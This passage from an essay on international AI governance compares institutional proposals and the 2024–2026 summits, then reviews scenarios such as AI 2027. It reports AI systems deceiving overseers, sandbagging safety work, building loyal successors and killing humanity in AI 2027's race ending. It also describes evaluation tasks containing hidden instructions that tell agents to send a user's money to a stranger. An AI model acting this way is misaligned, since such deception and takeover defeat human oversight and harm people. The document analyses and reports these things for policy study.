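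The agency would also depend on governments to give it access and to act on what it found. A planned US-Saudi nuclear deal does not oblige Saudi Arabia to accept the IAEA's wider inspection powers, as Murphy (2026) reports in *Saudi Arabia preparing to grant IAEA more intrusive powers, Grossi says*. In February the IAEA was still asking Iran for access that it called "indispensable and urgent", according to the Times of Oman's *IAEA urges Iran to allow it to inspect all of its nuclear* (2026). The IAEA's board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, but China and the United States can each veto action there. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) also describes a growing workload and continuing budget constraints.

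Belfield expects China would stay out of an AI agency because of its rivalry with the United States, its anger over export controls and Western fears of spying. Without China, the agency could tell the US government whether an American company was following the rules, but not whether a Chinese rival was holding back, which the government would most want to know before ordering a pause.

### A club for chips and models

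A club would give countries a reason to accept inspection. Under Belfield's version, the Secure Chips Agreement, countries could import large numbers of the most advanced AI chips only if the International AI Agency found that they met its standards. He models it on the part of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that restricts nuclear exports to countries without inspections. The first members would be the main suppliers, namely the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. They would need little money because they already run export controls. Belfield does not set out a voting rule, but a similar club of nuclear exporters decides by consensus.

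The agreement would cover only about one in 400,000 of the world's chips. Belfield argues that countries can't easily stockpile them, because a new generation makes the old one uncompetitive within a few years. He also points out that the club, unlike ordinary export controls, would offer China a way to regain access by proving that it complies.

The club's penalty would work slowly. A company that has just trained a model capable of research already owns the chips to run it, and losing access to the next generation of chips might not hurt it for a year or two. By then, the model could have helped build several successors. In the hypothetical case, the United States, the club's most important member, would also have to support penalizing its own company. The club would therefore have more influence over countries that hope to catch up than over the leader.

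Belfield's club could also lose its leverage over China. Each refusal to sell chips gives Chinese companies another reason to make their own, and if they succeed, China would have no need to join. Belfield thought in 2024 that this was years, if not decades, away. Other buyers, such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, might resent rules written by their suppliers. Members may also care more about sales and secure supplies than about safety. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* describes how countries could make joint purchases within Pax Silica, an American-led grouping on AI supply chains that shares members with Belfield's club but has a different purpose.

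Ho and colleagues suggested also offering access to AI models, through their proposed Frontier AI Collaborative. A model that could do its own research would be a strong reason to join, but every government that received the weights could start improving it. Selling supervised access from a central data centre would be safer, though members would then depend on whoever ran it.

### Why CERN is a poor match

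"CERN for AI" is a popular name for very different projects. Ho and colleagues use it for a laboratory for safety research, while Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, uses it for a merger of the leading frontier projects. The original CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Twelve countries created it in the 1950s because none of them alone could rival American or Soviet science, according to Science Business' *The European Commission is playing with words*. Members pay roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on the governing council. Chatham House describes CERN's main function as providing equipment that would otherwise be prohibitively expensive.

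Frontier AI shares CERN's high equipment costs but none of the advantages that made international cooperation easier there. Physicists near Chicago were also looking for the Higgs boson, but they lost only prestige when CERN found it in 2012. The particle had no commercial or military use, so CERN could publish its results and welcome scientists from rival countries, and it did not have to persuade any company to give up a profitable business.

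A joint laboratory for safety research would avoid some of the rivalry. Its researchers could study companies' new models and look for ways to control them, but only if the companies let them. Ho and colleagues expected companies to hesitate because visiting researchers might copy a model or learn how to reproduce it. They also worried that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where the dangerous work was happening.

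### One lawful laboratory

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed a much stronger body in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that can do nearly all economically valuable human work. MAGIC would be the only institution in the world legally allowed to build advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about a twentieth of Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Cloud-computing companies would enforce the ban inside each country, governments would check on one another, and members would deny chips to countries that refused to join.

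The laboratory would be cut off from the internet and might be located in a neutral country such as Singapore. Its scientists would work in separate groups and face prison for revealing secrets. They would first try to match existing models with safer designs, and would build something more capable only after proving that those designs were safe. Any country could join and share in the benefits, though not all would have access to the research. Hausenloy and colleagues gave no voting rule or formula for contributions, and they deliberately did not address whether governments would agree to the plan.

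Under MAGIC, the American company could not lawfully have trained its model. If MAGIC's own scientists built a model that could do research, they could stop and study it without worrying about a lawful rival. But a government that secretly broke the ban would have the race to itself, like the lone racer in the first section's game, so the temptation to cheat would be strong and the inspections would have to be very good. The American and Chinese governments would also have to end their leading AI companies' most important work. They might do so after a frightening accident, but the proposal includes no plan for persuading them before one.

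In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) suggest that the US and Chinese governments jointly back the world's best AI laboratory, which they call OpenSeek. High pay and ample computing power would attract leading researchers from both countries. In the version on Lawfare, they call leaks between the two sides "a feature", because the purpose is to progress together. Both governments would learn of the research model at the same time, which would remove one cause of panic. But this works only if neither government has a better laboratory at home, and each would be tempted to use what it learned at OpenSeek to build one. Belfield considers a joint US-Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable.

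Demis Hassabis has expressed some support for cooperation of this kind. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company were willing to join. He answered "I think so", and added that he had always hoped developers would collaborate scientifically as AGI drew near (*Hassabis on the future of AI*, 2026). The essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction* objects mainly to the order of events. It would support a joint laboratory that came with a credible pause, but does not expect one, and would rather begin with a political agreement and an inspection body.

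### Projects led by the United States

In 2024 an advisory commission urged the US Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI (*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, 2025). Two proposals would bring allies into such a project. Belfield bases one of them on the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the United States developed with allies who shared the cost and received different levels of access. His AI project would include the US government, democratic allies and the leading companies. The US government would make the decisions after consulting the other members, who could leave if they objected.

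*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, proposes a project modelled on Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and eventually superintelligence. China could join later as an ordinary member. Countries that stayed out would still get a share of the profits if they stopped training frontier models.

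Votes would be allocated by investment. The United States would have 52 percent, the other founders 15 percent between them, and all countries in good standing 10 percent, leaving 23 percent for later investors. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

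The United States could meet the two-thirds rule alone, because companies could buy shares but not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 percent and their shares were excluded from the count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent. It would then need only the agreement of five other founders, a condition that the draft treaty attached to the proposal omits.

A company in a member country would need the project's approval for any training run above 10^27 FLOP. It would also have to accept oversight to verify that it was not giving its model the ability to automate much of AI research. The American company's model would probably break this rule, although developers sometimes discover an ability only after training. If the project built the model, the founders would have to decide whether using it for their own research counted as deployment. If they decided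 it did not, the United States could proceed with its simple majority. The other founders' leaders would have access to kill switches in the data centres, but half of the computing power would be in the United States.

Intelsat is a better match for an AGI project than CERN because it made money and had strategic value. But each country that joined Intelsat made the satellite network more useful to the others, whereas part of AGI's value to a government is that its rivals do not have it. The Soviet Union did not join Intelsat during the Cold War and set up its own network, Intersputnik, in 1971. China could likewise stay out of an American-led AGI project and start its own.

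### A laboratory without the two leaders

Other countries could also build their own laboratory. Popa-Fabre, Prud'homme and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that a partnership of "bridge powers" could produce frontier models by pooling chips, researchers and data. According to the Paris Peace Forum's summary of the report, the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI computing power, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. The Centre for Future Generations estimated in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* that a European laboratory would need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 superchips to be competitive by 2026.

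Such a laboratory would have no authority over the American company. It might give its members enough expertise to understand what the company had built, and something to offer in negotiations. It would also be another competitor, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding competitors nearly always made a disaster more likely. Ho and colleagues give a reason to expect the opposite, because a neutral coalition with its own advanced AI could make falling behind less disastrous for a country, weakening the urge to race.

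### The danger of a single project

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) concludes, with much uncertainty, that merging the leading Western projects would probably do more harm than good because it could create a more dangerous concentration of power, even if it reduced racing. Competing companies have the skill and motive to expose each other's misconduct, and they have to sell their best systems to keep up. A single project could keep its best system for itself. It would also work closely with one government, and a small group inside it could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them.

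In the imaginary case, employees of a rival company today might recognise signs that the laboratory had automated its research and warn the public. In a single project, the people deciding whether to announce the discovery could be those with the most to gain from hiding it.

Forethought also doubts that a merger would make the race with China less intense. Pooling American chips might lengthen the American lead and leave more time for caution, but China could respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the American model. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, but it would be a more attractive target and, if it grew large enough, could have even more people and buildings to protect.

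Including other countries is supposed to prevent one president from dominating them, since allies would not agree to help with that. But Belfield and Forethought both leave everyday control with the United States because they think it would otherwise refuse to join. Any change that gave the allies a stronger check would make American participation less likely. Forethought's draft treaty calls for a permanent settlement by 2045, or five years after AGI if that comes sooner. By then, as Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns, the first project to build AGI might already be able to decide what happens to the rest of the world, and it would then have little reason to renegotiate.

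### Choosing and combining

The proposals differ most in what they require from the two leading countries and in what they could do about the research model:

| Body | Members | Money and votes | Needed from the US and China | Response to the research model | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Most governments | Small voluntary budget; consensus | Scientists and acceptance of findings | Explains it, if the company reveals it | Reports arrive too late |
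| Inspection agency | Most governments, perhaps without China | Members' dues; board majority | Access to data centres and models | Tests it and alerts governments | A government refuses access or ignores the result |
| Chip club | Chip suppliers and approved buyers | Little money; probably consensus | US support for penalties; Chinese need for foreign chips | Withholds future chips | The penalty comes too slowly, or China makes its own chips |
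| MAGIC | Any country | Not specified | An end to their companies' frontier work | Bans it outside MAGIC and studies it inside | A secret rival project |
| US-led project | US and allies | Investment; US majority on most matters | US willingness to share control; Chinese restraint | Restricts it outside the project; the US may decide its use inside | Abuse of power or a Chinese rival |
| Bridge-power laboratory | Countries other than the US and China | Pooled public and private money | Continued access to chips | Offers its members expertise | Falls behind, or adds to the race |

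Governments could set up more than one of these institutions. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* reports that many scholars expect, or advocate, a mixture of overlapping institutions. The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would treat AI systems differently according to their risk. Low-risk systems would need no international rules, higher-risk ones would need licences, and very high-risk ones could exist only in a joint laboratory. Members would ban the most extreme systems until they knew how to make them safe. The research model might well fall into the third group, and the company would then have to hand over its most valuable product.

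Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a plan in case governments have not built an institution in time. When AI crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would stop frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. A month is very short, given that the 1945 conference that wrote the UN Charter took two months even though the great powers had already prepared a draft.

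Nearly all these arrangements would take effect only after somebody reported what a model could do. The more a company stands to lose from a worrying test result, the stronger its reason not to run the test. Independent testers and legal protection for employees who speak up would weaken that incentive, and a government can introduce both without waiting for an international body.

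## Summits and safety institutes, 2024 to early 2026

Governments have built none of the stronger institutions in these proposals. Between 2024 and early 2026, they continued the summits that began at Bletchley and linked their new safety institutes in a network. AI improved quickly in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues reported that the length of tasks agents could handle was doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would have grown about eightfold in the 21 months between the Seoul and New Delhi summits. Over the same period, the word "safety" disappeared from the summits' declarations.

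| Declaration | Signatories | US and Britain | China | Uses of "safety" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul leaders, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | 8 |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Signed | Did not sign | About 20 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | Refused | Signed | 4 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN farming fund | Signed | Signed | 0 |

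Counting how often a word appears is a crude measure, because governments can discuss the same danger under another name. But their descriptions of the danger also became vaguer.

### Seoul, May 2024

The leaders met online on 21 May, and ministers from a larger group of countries met the next day. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024), the leaders called safety, innovation and inclusivity "inter-related goals", whereas safety had been the main subject at Bletchley.

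Ministers at the AI Seoul Summit recognised in the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) that AI could pose severe risks if it gave terrorists or other non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. They also worried about AI that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, deceiving people or copying itself without permission. This is the most concrete description of loss of control in any summit text of these years.

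The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals before the next summit, in France. This was a useful goal, because uncertainty about where the danger began ruined cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment. The Paris statement contains no thresholds and does not mention the plan. Companies set their own limits instead, under commitments they had made in Seoul.

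China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration and sent officials to the ministers' session, but it signed neither Seoul text. The governments' most specific warning therefore lacked the signature of one of the two countries whose agreement mattered most.

### Paris, February 2025

The final statement of France's AI Action Summit is mostly about access to AI, innovation, jobs and energy use (Prime Minister of Canada, 2025). Two of its four uses of "safety" are in a sentence praising the earlier summits. The signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", but did not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

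The United States gave no official reason for refusing to sign, according to the Law Gazette. Vice President JD Vance did set out the administration's position in a speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety.

Vance argued that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, and that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He said regulation would also protect the largest companies. Small firms already struggled with the legal costs of European privacy law, he said, and the people demanding the strictest AI rules were very often from established companies. He argued that when such a company asked for safety regulation, politicians should ask whether the public or the company would benefit. He was willing to accept international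 rules that encouraged the creation of AI, but warned other governments against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

Vance did think AI could be dangerous in the hands of hostile governments. He said authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence, and that the United States would keep its chips and models away from them. He also warned that countries buying cheap technology from these regimes risked "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

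A country that sees a rival as the danger will naturally try to stay ahead of it, while a danger from the technology itself can give both sides a reason to slow down. Vance offered no argument against the possibility that AI could escape control or help terrorists. Like LeCun in 2023, he was suspicious of large companies, but neither man's suspicion shows whether the companies' warnings are true.

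Britain's stated objection was almost the opposite of Vance's. In the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, a government spokesperson said the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. Five months later, the British minister Twycross (2025) gave the same reasons in a letter to a member of the House of Lords. Downing Street denied that the American refusal had influenced Britain's decision, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

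The British explanation is hard to reconcile with Britain's decision a year later to sign the New Delhi declaration, which is no clearer about global governance and does not mention national security. Both times, Britain made the same choice as the United States, which is consistent with a wish to stay close to Washington but does not prove it.

### New Delhi, February 2026

India's AI Impact Summit was the first of these summits held in a developing country. Its New Delhi Declaration had 88 endorsements at the close, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The list kept by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has since grown to 92 and includes China, the United States, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and no country with a leading AI developer refused to endorse the declaration.

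The declaration was easy to sign. Its endorsers want to spread AI's benefits through cheaper access, training, scientific cooperation and energy efficiency, and they mostly "take note" of projects that countries may choose to join. The text contains the word "voluntary" ten times and never mentions "risk", although it includes a short passage on making AI secure and trustworthy.

A revised draft of the declaration, preserved in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), circulated in Brussels nine days before the declaration's date. The draft is almost identical to the final version and already lacks the language of safety, so that language was not removed in last-minute bargaining. The second *International AI Safety Report*, which includes evidence on biological weapons and loss of control, came out the same month. The United States had declined to endorse that report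 but signed the declaration.

### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting devoted to AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024. According to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), the American team consisted of technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese team included political and foreign-policy officials. The conversation drifted from AI's risks to politics and trade, and the Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its technology industry.

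In *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser at the time of the Geneva talks, concedes that they produced no significant results but adds that the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

At a meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Sullivan writes that this simple statement took more than a year to negotiate. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so if China agreed, it would be seen to differ from its partner.

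The Lima statement applied only to the decision to use nuclear weapons. It did not restrict AI that warns of a missile attack or recommends targets, although an error in either could lead a human to make a terrible decision. It did not mention conventional weapons or frontier models, and it included no way to verify compliance. MacCarthy and Schonander point out that it was not a formal agreement and neither country's restraint depended on the other's. Each government already favoured the policy, and the two had negotiated when and where to announce it.

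The statement was therefore barely coordination, since neither side changed its behaviour because it expected the other to do the same. Its value was in reassurance. Each president now knew that the other had publicly rejected automation, which slightly reduced the temptation to automate for fear of being slower. Both could also cite the statement against any later claim that the subject was too sensitive to discuss. But neither country gave up anything it wanted, so the statement is weak evidence that they would have agreed to limits on their most valuable AI.

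### A network of institutes

At Seoul the leaders also endorsed closer work between their institutes in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (Office of the President of the Republic of Korea, 2024). The resulting International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States, which became its first chair. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement but were not members at the launch (CSIS, *The AI Safety Institute International Network*, 2024).

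China was absent from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, though IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) still treated its inclusion as a possibility. Around the time of the Paris summit, Chinese universities, laboratories and think tanks launched the China AI Safety and Development Association and presented it as the country's counterpart to the foreign institutes. It is a coalition with no single government laboratory that tests models, and much of its work is representing China in discussions abroad. Foreign institutes can still test many Chinese models because their developers publish the weights. But an agreement on pacing would require examining models that Chinese companies have not yet released, which the foreign institutes cannot do.

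The network had published three joint tests by November 2026. American, British and Singaporean experts led the first, a pilot that tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages. The main lesson was that small differences in method could change the results, according to a launch fact sheet from the US standards agency, NIST (2024). The second tested conversations in several languages.

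*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. All ten members except the United States took part, though the testers used some of its code. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of private information. The testers gave two models about 160 tasks in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools. Some tasks were plainly criminal, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but contained a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger, or a list of messages to post that included a password.

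The larger model behaved acceptably in about 46 percent of tasks on average and the smaller one in about 23 percent, compared with best results of about 99 percent in the second exercise. A model also failed if it refused an innocent request or couldn't complete it, so not every failure involved harm. About 30 percent of innocent tasks in English failed in execution. Seah and colleagues warn that the models and tasks differed between the two exercises, and treat the lower scores only as a sign that agents may be harder to make safe.

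Two other models graded the agents' work, and people checked the grades. The people disagreed with the models' grades in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grading model and the language, usually because the model was too lenient. Automatic grading is much cheaper than human grading, but these models were too unreliable to use for deciding whether a company had broken an agreement.

Britain led the hacking part of the exercise. Testers from Britain, Australia and the EU gave two other models the same challenges and varied one setting at a time. Raising the "temperature", which makes a model's answers more random, significantly reduced one model's success and had no effect on the other's. Two governments could therefore test the same model honestly and get different results. If a treaty depended on those results, they would have to agree on the settings in advance.

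The network also did not give every member the ability to test. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the members' roles and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, with accompanying tools, for the third exercise, but the records do not show it running a model. They do not show Canada, a wealthier country, running one either, so national wealth is not the whole explanation. Either country may have preferred this division of work, but a government that supplies only tasks and translations still has to trust the institute that runs the test.

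Some members have continued to work in smaller groups. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), the Singaporean and South Korean institutes followed up the third exercise by studying how agents handled sensitive data in 12 routine office tasks.

### Dropping "safety" from the names

Three days after the Paris summit, Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would not deal with bias or free speech. In June 2025 the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) attributed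 the network's new name to its long-term priorities and the pace of AI development.

The work changed less than the names did. According to UK AISI, the members published shared advice on automated testing in February 2026 and later met in Seoul to extend it. In Britain, "security" still covered much of what Sunak's government had meant by "safety".

The US government first described the network as a way to advance the science of AI safety and cooperate on research. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) instead states that the American centre takes part to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is unlikely to join a network whose founder describes its own role this way.

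### Why attention faded

The summit agenda had begun to widen before Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. The leaders at Seoul had already put innovation beside safety, and their declaration of May 2024 refers to the coming "AI Action Summit", so France had dropped "safety" from the title about six months before the US election. Trump's return explains the American refusal to sign in Paris and the new name of the American institute, but his officials did not make the 58 other countries sign a statement with so little about danger. The hosts may have softened their texts in the hope of an American signature, which India obtained, but there is no direct evidence of this.

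DeepSeek, a Chinese company, gave governments another reason to worry about falling behind. In January 2025 it released a strong, inexpensive reasoning model, and shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent, according to DW's account of the Paris summit. A close rival makes it riskier for the leader to slow down, and a cheap model encourages other countries to think they can catch up. But DeepSeek can't have started the turn, for the same reason that Trump can't. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released the model and a week before the shares fell, so the shock probably strengthened a decision his administration had already made.

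Commercial motives fit the timing of the change better. Summit hosts choose the agenda, and France and India both wanted investment. President Macron announced €109 billion in investment around the time of the Paris summit, and *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost for India. Most of the countries that joined the later summits have no frontier developer to restrain, so they had more to gain from talking about access to AI than about its dangers. American business also welcomed the change. Richards (2025), of the US Chamber of Commerce, called Vance's speech a "much-needed paradigm shift". But a host can seek investment and still discuss risk, as Sunak did at Bletchley, which he hoped would attract AI companies to Britain.

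The lack of a visible disaster made it easier for politicians to stay silent about AI risk. By early 2026, three years after the pause letter, AI had caused nothing comparable to the Cuban missile crisis or the ozone hole, and politicians who had heard warnings of extinction in 2023 could reasonably ask what had happened since. But the lack of a disaster can't by itself explain the decline in concern, because there had been no disaster in 2023 either, when concern was growing. It may have mattered later because the warnings were no longer new and governments had other reasons to move on.

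In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos model had found previously unknown flaws in software, and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point in the effort to restart talks between China and the United States. Trump and Xi agreed to the talks in May. Trump was still president, the two countries were still competing, and the commercial rewards had not shrunk. The main change was a concrete demonstration of danger, which suggests that the earlier lack of one had mattered a good deal. But the danger was that criminals and terrorists might obtain a powerful tool, which both governments already feared. They could find it harder to agree on evidence that an AI system might escape control.

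## Scenarios, books and public opinion, 2024 to 2026

While government summits were focusing less on AI's dangers, several writers outside government reached large audiences with detailed accounts of how superintelligence might arrive. They agreed that it could come within years and end in catastrophe, but disagreed about the source of the danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner feared that China would build it first. Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors feared that a race would lead both the United States and China to make mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares thought that superintelligence would kill everyone, whoever built it. Only the last two accounts give the United States a strong reason to seek an agreement with China before gaining a large lead.

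### The rival as the danger

Aschenbrenner worked on safety research at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages. He extended the trends in computing power and algorithms that had led from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and concluded that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. Companies could then, he argued, run millions of automated researchers and make a decade's progress in a year or less.

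Aschenbrenner thought that even a modest lead in superintelligence could give a country a decisive military advantage, and that American laboratories were doing almost nothing to keep their secrets from China. He expected the US government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, as it had with the atomic bomb. He also took loss of control seriously, and wanted a large lead partly because a country that was two years ahead, rather than two months, could spend months on safety without being overtaken.

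He did leave room for a deal. Once the United States and its allies were too far ahead for China to win, they would offer it a share of the benefits in return for giving up the race. But Chinese officials can read the essays, and if they believed them, they would expect the United States to seek a permanent advantage. They would then have good reason to speed up, steal the technology or attack before it was ready. Katzke and Futerman's argument that racing makes great-power war more likely applies to this plan.

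### The race as the danger

*AI 2027*, a story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published on 3 April 2025, follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Kokotajlo had left OpenAI in 2024.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research, and by early 2026 its models are speeding up its algorithmic progress by 50 percent. China responds by merging its laboratories. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model, and the American president orders cyberattacks in return. By September, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 and making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, while China's DeepCent is two months behind.

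Agent-4 has developed goals of its own, because its training rewarded success at tasks much more reliably than honesty. Researchers notice that Agent-4 does better at some safety work when they add random noise to the model, as if it had been using part of its ability to sabotage that work. Someone leaks their memo to *The New York Times*. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to stop using Agent-4, based on circumstantial evidence and with China close behind.

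In the "race" ending, they carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals, and both governments hand more and more decisions to AI. In 2029 the two countries agree to replace their systems with a jointly designed one, unaware that both existing systems have been deceiving them. By 2030 the AI has built enough robots to manage without people, and it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon.

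In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. Researchers catch Agent-4 lying, shut it down and build a less capable model whose reasoning they can read. In December 2027 diplomats discuss a treaty with inspections, but neither government wants to appear to give in, and they reach no agreement. The two countries make a deal the following summer, but China's AI has secretly betrayed its makers to the American one. Humanity survives, and a small group of Americans controls the technology.

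Both endings include a treaty between China and the United States, and in both the treaty is a deception arranged by AI. China wants arms control from August 2027, when it realises that it is losing, but its approaches to American diplomats fail, and human diplomats never negotiate a treaty of their own.

### How they wrote it

According to its introduction, *AI 2027* draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and companies in an unfolding crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw it away and started again. They say they aimed for predictive accuracy and are not recommending either ending.

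Eli Lifland, one of the team, gives more detail in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety research. He says they tried to write a happier ending in which the world slowed down for longer than two or three months, but could not find political assumptions that seemed realistic. His account is a useful record of where informed people got stuck, but weak evidence that a longer slowdown is impossible. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the same team's *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, does include a verified deal between the two countries. Lifland says that in the new scenario the US government behaves as the team hopes it would.

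The team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI that could outperform people at nearly everything, but their median estimates were later. According to Lifland, Kokotajlo's median was 2028 when they published and had moved to 2030 by the time of the interview. Lifland said his own was about 2035. Both had therefore become less worried about 2027, though they still gave it a serious chance.

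Others found the story too hopeful. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay on the website of MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky founded, calls the race ending the only realistic one and criticizes the other ending for its "wildly optimistic miracles."

### Forecasts, scenarios and novels

A forecast attaches a probability to a stated outcome, so anyone can score it later, while a scenario describes one path in detail. Each added detail makes the story easier to imagine but less likely to come true. If a scenario makes ten independent guesses, each with an 80 percent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is 11 percent. Lifland recalls that the team gave a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 percent to the particular goals it chose for the AIs in its scenario.

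Choosing the most likely event at every step does not solve the problem. Lifland gives the example of an astonishing event with a 3 percent chance of happening in any given month. A cautious writer would leave it out every time, yet it has a 52 percent chance of happening at least once in two years. The fairest test of a scenario is probably whether people would behave as it describes at the main turning points, but a scenario judged this way is much harder to prove wrong than a forecast.

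A novelist can choose the ending that moves readers most, even if it is implausible. Like a novel, *AI 2027* was written partly to engage readers, and Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the drafts for that purpose.

The three forms also differ in what they tell readers about the other side. A forecast can give a 20 percent chance of catastrophe without mentioning China. A scenario has to include China, because its author must decide what China does next. A novel can take readers inside the rival's government and may make its fears seem reasonable, but the novelist has invented those fears.

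A story's portrayal of the rival can affect an official's choice more than its portrayal of the danger. Suppose an American official playing the two-state game in the first section puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.2 and the chance of Chinese restraint at 50 percent. Holding back is worthwhile only if the chance of Chinese restraint is above 62 percent, so the official races. If a frightening story raises the official's estimate of catastrophe to 0.3, that threshold falls to 36 percent and the official should hold back. But if the same story is full of Chinese spies and lowers the official's estimate of Chinese restraint to 30 percent, racing still looks better, despite the official's greater fear of catastrophe.

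None of these writers had special knowledge of what Chinese leaders believe. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, interviewed for The New York Times' *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, finds it hard to call the competition a race because the two countries have such different goals for AI. The Economist's *Xi Jinping and China's plan to beat America in the AI race* also describes China as more interested in using AI in production. If Chan and The Economist are right, both *Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* make China look more committed to superintelligence than it is, and Americans who rely on these scenarios will be too pessimistic about a deal. Alibaba's announced plan to build superintelligence is evidence against this view. China's own publications, including the November 2026 essay on extinction risk in the Communist Party journal *Qiushi*, are a better guide than either scenario.

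### Superintelligence itself as the danger

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025, and it became a *New York Times* bestseller. They argue that because engineers train modern AI instead of designing it piece by piece, nobody can simply choose its goals or read them off afterwards. A system trained to succeed will pursue goals, but probably not quite the ones its makers intended. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because it provided energy, but people then invented sweeteners that provide none. They conclude that a superintelligence with slightly wrong goals could and would take the resources people need to live, leaving them no chance to learn from the mistake.

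The middle of the book tells the story of an invented AI called Sable. The book concludes that every country must stop developing advanced AI, under a treaty that governments would enforce, if necessary, by destroying illegal data centres.

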